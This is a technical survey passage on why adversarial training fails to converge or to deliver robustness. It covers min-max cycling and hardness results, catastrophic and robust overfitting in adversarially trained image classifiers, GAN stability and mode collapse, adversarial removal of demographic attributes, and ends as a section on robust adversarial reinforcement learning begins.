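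Mourrat constructs a smooth game on a square that satisfies the condition for both players and has a single equilibrium. Near the centre, the game is xy with added curvature, and its eigenvalues are about −0.25 ± i, so training that starts close enough converges. If training starts in a certain region further out, the players circle forever. The result holds even if the loss is strongly convex for the model. It is for training with infinitely small steps, though Mourrat expects it to carry over to ordinary training. Earlier work had shown that modified versions of the training method converge under this condition if one player is fast enough relative to the other.

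Hsieh and colleagues found cycles that also trap the more advanced methods. One of their examples is f = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), where ε is small. The extra term pushes the players outwards near the origin and inwards far from it. Over one turn at radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. The push and pull cancel when these averages are equal, at r² = 4/3. Training from almost any start therefore ends up close to a circle of radius 1.15. This circle passes through no stationary point (a point where both players' gradients are zero).

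Simultaneous, extragradient and optimistic methods can all provably become trapped by such cycles, as can versions that alternate, average or take several opponent steps. The proof assumes that the learning rate decays towards zero. The extragradient correction is proportional to the learning rate, so it fades as training continues and the method follows the same path as plain gradient training. In experiments, methods with small fixed learning rates and the optimiser Adam also failed on these games.

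A second example has a stable stationary point, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels training that starts outside the cycle. The long-run average of such a path settles at a point where the gradients are not zero, so a plot of the averaged weights can look flat while the weights themselves keep cycling.

The same paper also shows that if all the eigenvalues at a stationary point have negative real parts, every method it covers converges there with high probability, given a close enough start and small enough steps. Hsieh and colleagues stress that nobody knows whether the cycles in their examples explain failures in large networks. The examples show that these methods are not guaranteed to converge in general, but they do not show how often training fails.

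### Settling at the wrong point

Training can also converge to a point that is bad for the model. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives an example of a game with no equilibrium in fixed choices. The model chooses x to minimize f(x, y) = (x − y)², and the opponent chooses y to maximize it, with both weights between 0 and 1. If the weights differ, the model can lower f by matching y, and if they are equal, the opponent can raise f by moving y to the end of the range farther from x.

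Gradient training still converges in this game. If it starts at x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, both gradients equal 0.2 in size and both updates reduce the weights by the same amount, so the weights fall together. The opponent's weight stops at 0, and the model's then approaches it. At (0, 0) the gradients are zero and the training curves are flat, but the opponent could raise the loss from 0 to 1 by jumping to y = 1. A loss of 1 is the highest possible for any x, whereas the best choice, x = 0.5, limits the loss to 0.25. If x starts below y instead, training ends at (1, 1), which is equally bad.

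Small changes do not reveal the problem. At (0, 0), an opponent that moves by 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01. Daskalakis and colleagues define an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium as a point where no move of size δ or less gains a player more than ε. How meaningful this is depends on δ:

- If δ is very small, every point qualifies, because the loss cannot change by ε over such a short distance.
- For somewhat larger δ, up to a limit set by ε and by how quickly the gradients change, a local equilibrium always exists.
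- If δ is comparable to the whole range of allowed strategies, there may be no such point, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

Jin and colleagues note that a model that commits first always has a best choice when the loss is continuous and the weights lie in a closed, bounded set. However, finding that choice is NP-hard in general. A local equilibrium therefore supports a safety claim only if the attacks outside its range are harmless for some other reason.

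### How hard local solutions are to find

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-complete when a joint constraint links the players' choices. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general algorithm. Finding such an equilibrium is among the hardest problems in this class, as is computing a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. The same paper also shows that any algorithm that can only query the loss and its gradient may need exponentially many queries, whereas finding an approximate local minimum for a single player takes a number proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error tolerance.

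For several years, the hardness proofs covered only problems with a joint constraint on the two players. In most adversarial training, each player chooses its own weights freely, so there was still hope that this case might be easier. Constraints can add a lot of difficulty. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear loss if the two players face different constraints.

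Two papers from 2026 closed the gap. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard when the only constraint is a separate range for each weight. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proved the matching query bound, showing that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of weights even if the required accuracy tightens only polynomially. This bound holds without any unproven assumption about PPAD, even with unlimited computation between queries. It also applies to approximate stationary points, a weaker target than the usual kinds of local solution.

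The problem remains in simpler games. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard even when the loss is a quadratic polynomial and each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) found the same difficulty in games between two teams of two players. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that in games with one weight per player, a deterministic algorithm may need a number of queries proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the allowed error. Making the answer 10,000 times more precise can therefore require 100 times as many queries. That increase is manageable, but the result rules out the much faster methods that work for convex-concave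 games.

These are all worst-case results about specially constructed losses, and a particular training run may be much easier. The hardness proofs for quadratic and team games also apply only when the solution must be highly precise, and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* leaves open whether a coarser approximation could be found efficiently. If the opponent's problem is concave, the opponent can reliably find its best response, and algorithms can find local solutions for a non-convex model in a polynomial number of queries. A neural-network attacker's problem is not normally concave.

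## Classifiers trained against perturbed inputs

Image classifiers avoid some of these difficulties because their adversary has no weights to train. The adversary is a search that starts afresh on each image, and the main risk is that it stops finding damaging pixel changes even though they still exist.

### The inner attack and the outer step

The training objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

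Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The perturbation δ can change each pixel value by at most ε, often 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The inner attack holds the weights fixed and searches for a δ that raises the loss. The outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from zero or from a random perturbation and repeats

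δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

At each step, projected gradient descent (PGD) moves each pixel by α in whichever direction raises the loss, then clips the total change to within the limit ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a classifier in 69 minutes with seven-step PGD and in 12 minutes with FGSM, though the FGSM run also used fewer epochs (passes through the training data).

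The maximum is taken inside the average, so each image has its own perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the attack must therefore solve a separate problem for each image. If the attack finds the worst perturbation every time, training minimises a single quantity, the worst-case loss. If the attack is too weak, the outer step lowers some other quantity, and the worst-case loss can rise unnoticed.

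The robustness claim is therefore an opponent claim, which depends on the strength of the attack, not on whether the weights have settled. Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows how close an attack came to it. Robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, is only an upper limit on its true robustness. A lower limit requires a proof, for example by randomised smoothing or bound propagation.

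### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them with 50-step PGD from 10 random starting points.

| Training attack (ε = 8/255) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from zero, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
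| Random start, step size 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step size 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two classifiers that scored zero had been reasonably robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a case on CIFAR-10 at around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who measured only accuracy under FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

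They start from the fact that FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the allowed range. They measured how close it was to linear by comparing the direction of the gradient at an image with its direction at a random point nearby. The average cosine between the two fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so a single gradient no longer showed which changes would do damage. In a very small network with four filters, one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible in deep networks.

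Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing that variety, forcing every PGD perturbation to change each pixel by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was nearly the same as with ordinary PGD (50.64% against 50.48%). They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start (45.35% against 45.60%).

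A random start only delays the collapse. It still led to 0% robust accuracy at ε = 10/255, and *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it moved the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes training on PGD attacks for a few batches whenever a collapse begins, after which the classifier recovers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences between gradients at nearby inputs. It prevented collapse even over 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

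### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Catastrophic overfitting is still a problem for low-compute training methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls it "a central obstacle" and describes PGD training as the de facto standard. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) says a systematic explanation is still missing, and compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger.

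One possible warning sign of collapse is a training attack that lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found a few such attacks before the collapse and proposed a penalty on them that reportedly eliminates the problem. However, in benchmark results from Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a version of this method averaged only 8.74% robust accuracy on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points between runs.

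Pan also saved the weights every 25 batches to examine the collapse at a finer scale. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and the steep part of the fall lasted only 75 batches. Afterwards, accuracy under three-step PGD was still 86%. The only advance warning was that the angle between the training attack and a PGD attack widened over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

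A running average of the weights remained robust throughout the collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights and evaluated the classifier along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. Reversing the change would therefore do little to reduce the training loss, which is what the optimiser minimises.

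Pan builds on a single-step method that collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10, and resets the weights to their running average whenever held-out accuracy under ten-step PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.49% but required more computation.

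The evidence for the remedy is thin, because the reset was triggered in only one of the four runs. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result also depended on the threshold. In the run that triggered the reset, final accuracy was 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points and 7.94% with a threshold of 10 points. The method does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average also loses its robustness.

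### Robust overfitting

Training with multi-step attacks makes a sudden collapse less likely, but robustness on test images can still decline gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on the test images (the share misclassified under attack) reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on several datasets.

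| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In this case the attack still works, and the classifier gets better at resisting it on the training images, but the improvement stops carrying over to new images. Training closer to convergence therefore makes the deployed classifier less safe. Under attack, the final weights misclassify about 820 more of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images than the best checkpoint does. Choosing when to stop training is thus a safety decision, and the last checkpoint is a poor default.

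The choice of checkpoint can also distort comparisons between methods. TRADES, a rival to plain PGD training, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which researchers typically saw as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% by stopping plain PGD training early, using the same architecture and a matching 20-step attack. In their own run of TRADES, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end of training.

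These figures come from checkpoints chosen using the test set, which developers should not use for selection. Rice and colleagues therefore repeated the selection for a smaller network, using 1,000 images held out of training. The chosen checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% of the best checkpoint in the run.

Other remedies did no better alone. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse. With the same smaller network, altering the training images with cutout and mixup gave final errors of 48.8% and 49.1%, respectively. Adding images labelled by another classifier gave an average final error of 47.1%, with large swings between epochs, but the best checkpoint had an error of 40.2%. This was the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping.

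Catastrophic and robust overfitting seem to be separate problems. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse seen in catastrophic overfitting, but robustness on test images still declined slightly when training ran past 30 epochs. Pan follows a benchmark procedure that now includes early stopping, measuring held-out accuracy under ten-step PGD after every epoch and keeping the best checkpoint.

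### When full best responses never settle

In ordinary adversarial training, the classifier updates its weights slightly after each attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if the classifier instead finds the best weights for the current perturbations before the next attack.

In this game, the label y is +1 or −1, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The features are independent given the label. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and its loss is max(0, 1 − y w·x) plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| is greater than ε. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the attacker can cancel or reverse its average relationship with the label.

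The attacker's best response is δ = −yε sign(w), which pushes both classes towards the decision boundary. Suppose a non-robust feature has μ = 0.01 and ε is 0.02:

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, so the attacker moves its mean for the +1 class from 0.01 to −0.01.
2. On the altered data, the feature points the other way, so the classifier switches to a negative weight.
3. The attacker reverses its shift, which moves the mean for the +1 class to 0.03.
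4. The classifier switches back to a positive weight, and the cycle repeats.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights do not converge if there are enough non-robust features, ε is more than twice the mean of each, and λ is large enough. The switching alone does not prove this, because the weights could shrink towards zero as they switch.

The game still has an equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which makes its mean zero for both classes. The feature is then useless to the classifier, and the penalty makes zero the feature's best weight. At zero weight, shifting the feature doesn't affect the loss, so the attacker also gains nothing by changing the shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium the classifier is robust, meaning that it gives zero weight to all non-robust features.

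They also prove that the equilibrium classifier is unique. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so two equilibrium classifiers would both be best responses to the same perturbations. The penalty on large weights allows only one best response, so the two must be identical.

To reach this classifier, a developer can substitute the attacker's formula into the loss, which becomes

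max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Training now accounts for the attacker's response. Each unit of weight on feature i adds at most |μᵢ| to the average margin but lets the attacker reduce it by ε, so a non-robust feature is not worth using.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two procedures on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating best responses gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Using the substituted loss instead raised accuracy under attack to 70% but lowered accuracy on unaltered data to 70%. On images of handwritten zeros and ones with ε = 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for the alternating method and 80% for the substituted loss.

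Those image experiments used five gradient steps per round. With only one step, the two methods performed similarly, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising, and a second step cut the alternating method's robust accuracy by 10%. The formulas suggest this is because both methods have the same loss gradient, −yx + ε sign(w) (leaving out the penalty), wherever the loss is positive and the perturbations match the current weights. The methods differ only once the classifier takes further steps against outdated perturbations. Standard PGD training computes new perturbations for every step, so this result is mainly a warning against reusing them.

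### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers should regularly test the classifier on held-out images with a stronger attack than the one used in training, and ship the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues detected catastrophic overfitting with five-step PGD on a single batch of training images, but detecting robust overfitting requires held-out images. A test run once per epoch may come after a collapse, so developers also need to keep earlier checkpoints.

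With 1,000 held-out images and a robust accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of many such scores tends to be partly due to luck, so the final figure should come from images that were not used to select that score.

The final test should also use a stronger attack than the one used to choose the checkpoint. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for one training method under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Changing the attack can also change which method scores best. In Pan's comparison, a single-step method called LIET scored higher than Pan's own under 50-step PGD (55.97% to 54.63%) but lower under AutoAttack (49.99% to 50.45%). One of Pan's collapsed runs also kept a high held-out score under ten-step PGD after it had lost its robustness on the test set.

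## Image generators and representations trained against a discriminator

The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) keeps its weights from one update to the next, unlike the attack on an image classifier. GAN training can therefore circle or diverge like any other two-player game.

Failure to converge is not a safety problem for most uses of a generator. A developer who wants attractive pictures can inspect the outputs and keep the best checkpoint, even if training never converged. Convergence matters for safety in two other uses.

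The first is synthetic data. A team developing a driving system may have few recordings of pedestrians on a motorway at night and train a generator to supply more. The safety claim is that the generated data cover rare dangerous scenes as well as ordinary ones. Mescheder and colleagues restate a result that supports this claim in theory: if both networks can represent any function, the only Nash equilibrium is a generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly and a discriminator that outputs zero on all of it.

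A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from its input. It can be trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race, from a discriminator trained to predict that attribute. The attribute is hidden only if no other classifier could predict it either, so the claim that it is hidden depends on how good the discriminator was.

### The Dirac-GAN

The Dirac-GAN is the example with one weight per player in which Mescheder and colleagues found circling. All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator has the weight θ and always outputs the point θ. The discriminator has the weight ψ and gives a point x the score ψx, where a high score means "generated". The generator lowers and the discriminator raises

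L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0),

where f is an increasing function that depends on the type of GAN.

When θ is positive, the discriminator raises ψ, which pushes θ down towards the data. ψ is at its largest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then lowers ψ until its slope reverses, which pushes θ back up and past 0 again.

The joint update direction is v = (−ψf′(ψθ), θf′(ψθ)). Its Jacobian at the equilibrium, θ = ψ = 0, has rows (0, −f′(0)) and (f′(0), 0). The eigenvalues satisfy λ² + f′(0)² = 0, so they are ±f′(0)i, and the two players' parameters circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

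A zero-centred gradient penalty supplies the pull by charging the discriminator for having any slope. Here the slope is ψ, so the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², and the second row of the Jacobian becomes (f′(0), −γ). The eigenvalues now satisfy λ² + γλ + f′(0)² = 0, so

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

With f′(0) = 1 and γ = 1, this gives −0.5 ± 0.87i, so simultaneous training that starts near the equilibrium converges to it for any learning rate below 1. If f(t) = t, the game without the penalty is the earlier example xy. From the same start and with the same learning rate of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium after 100 simultaneous steps is 0.008 with the penalty, compared with 1.64 without it.

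At γ = 2 the rotation disappears and both eigenvalues are −1. A stronger penalty slows training again. At γ = 10 the eigenvalues are about −0.1 and −9.9, and the −0.1 eigenvalue makes the final approach slow, because a nearly flat discriminator gives the generator only a small gradient. The penalty doesn't move the solution, since the discriminator's slope is already zero at equilibrium.

### What the convergence proofs cover

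The table gives the local convergence results Mescheder and colleagues report for several methods. The results in the middle column apply when the real and generated data are spread smoothly over the whole space of possible images. Almost every combination of pixel values is noise, so photographs don't meet this condition, and the last column is the relevant one for image generators.

| Method | Smoothly spread data | General case |
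|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Converges | Not always |
| WGAN (limits the discriminator's slope) | Not always | Not always |
| WGAN-GP (pushes the slope towards 1) | Not always | Not always |
| DRAGAN (another penalty not centred on zero) | Converges | Not always |
| Instance noise (adds noise to the discriminator's inputs) | Converges | Converges |
| Consensus optimisation (penalises both players' gradients) | Converges | Converges |
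| Zero-centred gradient penalty | Converges | Converges |

The negative convergence results for WGAN and WGAN-GP apply when the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step, as it usually does. A WGAN does converge if the developer trains the discriminator to its optimum before each generator step. WGAN-GP has also worked well in practice, and Mescheder and colleagues do not explain why.

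Their main theorem covers two zero-centred penalties, R1 and R2. R1 penalises the discriminator's slope at real images, and R2 penalises it at generated ones. Either is enough for training to converge, given small learning rates and a start close to the solution. The theorem also assumes the realisable case, in which some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data exactly. The loss must satisfy f′(0) ≠ 0 and f″(0) < 0, and the discriminator must be able to detect any small departure from the data. A discriminator too weak to recognise a rare kind of scene would violate this last assumption.

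R1 alone can fail when training starts from random weights, which are not close to the solution. A powerful discriminator can be flat around the real images and still be very steep elsewhere. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small GANs on StackedMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits combined into 1,000 equally common classes. With R1 alone, training diverged early and the discriminator's slope at generated images exploded, but adding R2 made training stable.

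### Mode collapse

Stability did not bring coverage. With the standard GAN loss and both penalties, the generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 classes. This is mode collapse, in which a generator produces only some of the kinds of output in the real data. (Researchers sometimes reserve that name for the extreme case of a few near-identical outputs and call the milder form mode dropping.)

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to standard discriminators scoring real and generated images separately. If a single boundary separates all real images from all generated ones, the generator can lower its loss by moving its outputs just across that boundary, without spreading them over the rest of the real data. Earlier work had shown that the standard loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind.

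Huang and colleagues' remedy is a relativistic loss, which replaces the separate scores for generated and real images with the difference between them, D(G(z)) − D(x). This keeps a boundary near every real image. With this loss and both penalties, the generator covered all 1,000 classes. They prove that training with the relativistic loss does not always converge without the penalties and that it converges locally with either one, but in their experiment, training with R1 alone still diverged at penalty strengths from 0.1 to 100.

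Huang and colleagues built a full generator, R3GAN, on this loss and removed many of the special techniques that earlier GANs had relied on. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, R3GAN scored 2.75 on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compared with 3.78 for the older StyleGAN2. FID compares the mean and spread of image features in real and generated sets, and lower is better. They had not tested R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 × 64 pixels or on large-scale text-to-image generation. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used R3GAN to generate embryo images from limited data, citing its stability.

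A good FID does not imply good coverage. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL has a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but a lower recall (0.47 against 0.57), which estimates how much of the real data lies within the range of the generator's output. Like FID, StyleGAN-XL's discriminator uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, and this can improve FID without making the images look better to people.

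StackedMNIST is a limited safety test because all its classes are equally common. A generator is more likely to omit a dangerous scene that makes up 1% of the data.

### When a 1% class disappears

Suppose 99% of a driving dataset shows ordinary traffic and 1% shows a pedestrian on the motorway. A judge rates each generated image for quality out of 100. Ordinary scenes average 80 and pedestrian scenes, which are harder to draw, average 70. A generator that produces both in these proportions averages 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 70 = 79.9. If it stops producing pedestrian scenes, its average rises to 80.

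The discriminator also barely detects the omission. Suppose the generator reproduces ordinary traffic perfectly but produces no pedestrian scenes, which are the dangerous class. Shown equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible discriminator labels every pedestrian scene real and every other scene generated, and is right 50.5% of the time. If the discriminator instead gives every image a score of zero, it could gain only 0.007 under the standard loss by switching to its best response, and the generator could gain nothing. The duality gap is therefore 0.007, about 0.5% of the 1.39 it would be if the discriminator could tell all real images from generated ones, so the pair is very close to equilibrium by this measure.

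Further training may not bring the class back. The best discriminator gives all ordinary scenes the same score, because real and generated ones differ only slightly in how common they are. Its slope is therefore zero at every image the generator produces, so the generator receives no signal to change. Moving 1% of its output to pedestrian scenes would help, but would require a large change to those images.

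Counting pedestrians directly in a sample of generated images is much more sensitive than either measure. If the generator produced pedestrians 1% of the time, a random sample of 500 images would have only a 0.7% chance of containing none. The count requires a reliable way to recognise pedestrians, and it doesn't measure variety among them, so a generator that always draws the same pedestrian would pass.

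### Adversarial losses in current image and video models

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps, have replaced GANs for most large-scale generation, but adversarial training is now used to speed them up. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes recent work that uses a discriminator to train image and video diffusion models to generate output in one or a few steps. These models are judged on quality, so they can be useful without reaching an equilibrium, and developers often stop training well before one.

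In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a generator and a discriminator with about 8 billion parameters each. Adversarial training applied directly to the diffusion model collapsed, so they first trained the model to imitate its own many-step output in one step. They also needed an approximate form of the R1 penalty, because the exact one requires second derivatives, which standard software for large models did not support. They penalised the change in the discriminator's score when they added a little noise to a real image. Without this penalty, the discriminator's loss fell to zero and the generator produced plain coloured panels.

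Even in the stable version, image quality began to degrade after a short period of training, so the image model uses a running average of the weights taken after 350 generator updates. Human raters preferred its one-step images to the original model's 25-step images for visual fidelity (a net preference of 37.2%) but not for structural correctness (−13.1%) or match to the prompt (−8.1%). *SeedVR2* (2025) applies the same approach to restoring low-quality video and changes the losses to make training more stable.

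Gradient penalties are now common in such systems. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) applies both R1 and R2 at every iteration when training a transformer GAN. But in *Adversarial Flow Models* by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), a standard transformer GAN with both penalties still diverged at all three strengths tested, with an FID of 172 to 178 after 20 epochs.

They attribute this to the lack of a single target. The standard objective requires the generated images to match the data as a whole but doesn't specify which noise input should become which image. Infinitely many assignments are equally good, and the generator drifts among them. They therefore added a loss that keeps each output close to its noise input, which favours one assignment. With this loss, the best FID after 20 epochs fell to 54.

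The added loss also pulls the generator away from the data, because the output that minimizes it is the noise itself. Keeping the loss's weight constant gave an FID of 29.4 after 100 epochs, while gradually reducing it gave 8.51. The largest standard-depth model eventually reached 2.38 when generating in a single step, though training still used other aids, including resetting the discriminator. The later *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) uses a discriminator to improve existing models that generate in many steps, and reports lowering one model's FID from 8.26 to 3.63.

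Some developers avoid a separate discriminator. *TwinFlow* (2025) argues that a GAN loss adds significant complexity and instead derives a training signal from the generator's own outputs.

*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) reports a failure that the discriminator's scores did not reveal. The method trains one-step image generators with a single adversarial loss. For each image, the discriminator receives features from a frozen vision network after a random mixing. Developers usually draw this mixing once and keep it. With this fixed mixing, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse, while the gap between the discriminator's average scores for real and generated images stayed large and almost constant.

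Li and colleagues replaced the mixing with a fresh random draw at six checkpoints. The gap fell from about 5.0 to about 0, so the discriminator worked only with the mixing it had trained on. They also trained simple new classifiers to tell real images from generated ones. These separated the two more easily with a fresh mixing than with the original, which suggests that the generator had mostly corrected the flaws that the original mixing exposed and left others in place.

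Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08, whereas two standard remedies for an overfitted discriminator reached only 14.46 and 14.38. Changing the gradient penalty improved it further, to 11.03. ROAD's discriminator gives each image many scores, and the usual penalty applies to the slope of their average. If one score has a slope of 10 and another −10, their average has a slope of zero, so there is no penalty. ROAD penalises each score's slope separately. Li and colleagues say the balance between the generator and the discriminator is still unsettled, since a larger frozen network made the results worse.

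### Hiding a sensitive attribute

The same weakness matters more when the discriminator's failure is used as the evidence of safety. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to turn tweets into representations. One classifier used the representation for a main task, such as predicting whether the tweet was positive or negative, and an adversary used it to predict a protected attribute. The encoder received the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, so it learned to make the adversary fail. The data were balanced, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

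For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to around chance early on and stayed there, ending at 49.0% after 50 epochs. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its representations. With the same architecture and data as the adversary, the attacker reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, an attacker reached 64.5% on the original data.

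The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results. "Mention" is the task of predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. The last column shows the share of the attacker's advantage over guessing that the adversarial training removed.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training | Advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
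| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

In all four cases the training adversary was at about 50%, which would suggest that nothing was left to find.

The training adversary had not reached its best response. The attacker had the same architecture, so the adversary could have scored 56.0% against the same encoder by using the attacker's weights. It scored 49.0%, which reversing every prediction would raise to 51.0%, so it fell at least 5 points short. During training, the encoder changes after each of the adversary's updates, and the encoder only has to defeat the adversary's current weights. It can do this by rearranging the information about race instead of removing it. An attacker trained on a frozen encoder has time to learn the new arrangement.

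Overfitting is another possible explanation, since the encoder might have hidden the attribute only in the tweets it trained on. To check this, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information remained even in the training data.

An average of 56.0% also understates how exposed some people are. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times with different random seeds. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 of roughly 10,000 tweets, and they were right about 776 (82%) of those. The race labels were predicted from dialect and location, which makes them unusually easy to recover from text.

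Making the adversary stronger helped only partly. For sentiment and race, neither enlarging the adversary nor periodically resetting its weights improved the result. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that developers should not trust the adversary's score and should test the frozen encoder with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data. That test can prove a leak but cannot rule one out, because a better attacker might recover more.

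## Reinforcement learning against an adversary or a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning can use an opponent to prepare a policy for conditions it has not encountered. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a protagonist performs a task, such as making a simulated robot walk, while an adversary pushes on the robot's body to make it fail. The game is zero-sum, and at each step both players observe the same state and act. Pinto and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 and trained the players in turns, holding one fixed while the other learned. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) traces this alternation to fictitious play, a procedure from game theory that often works well but does not guarantee convergence.

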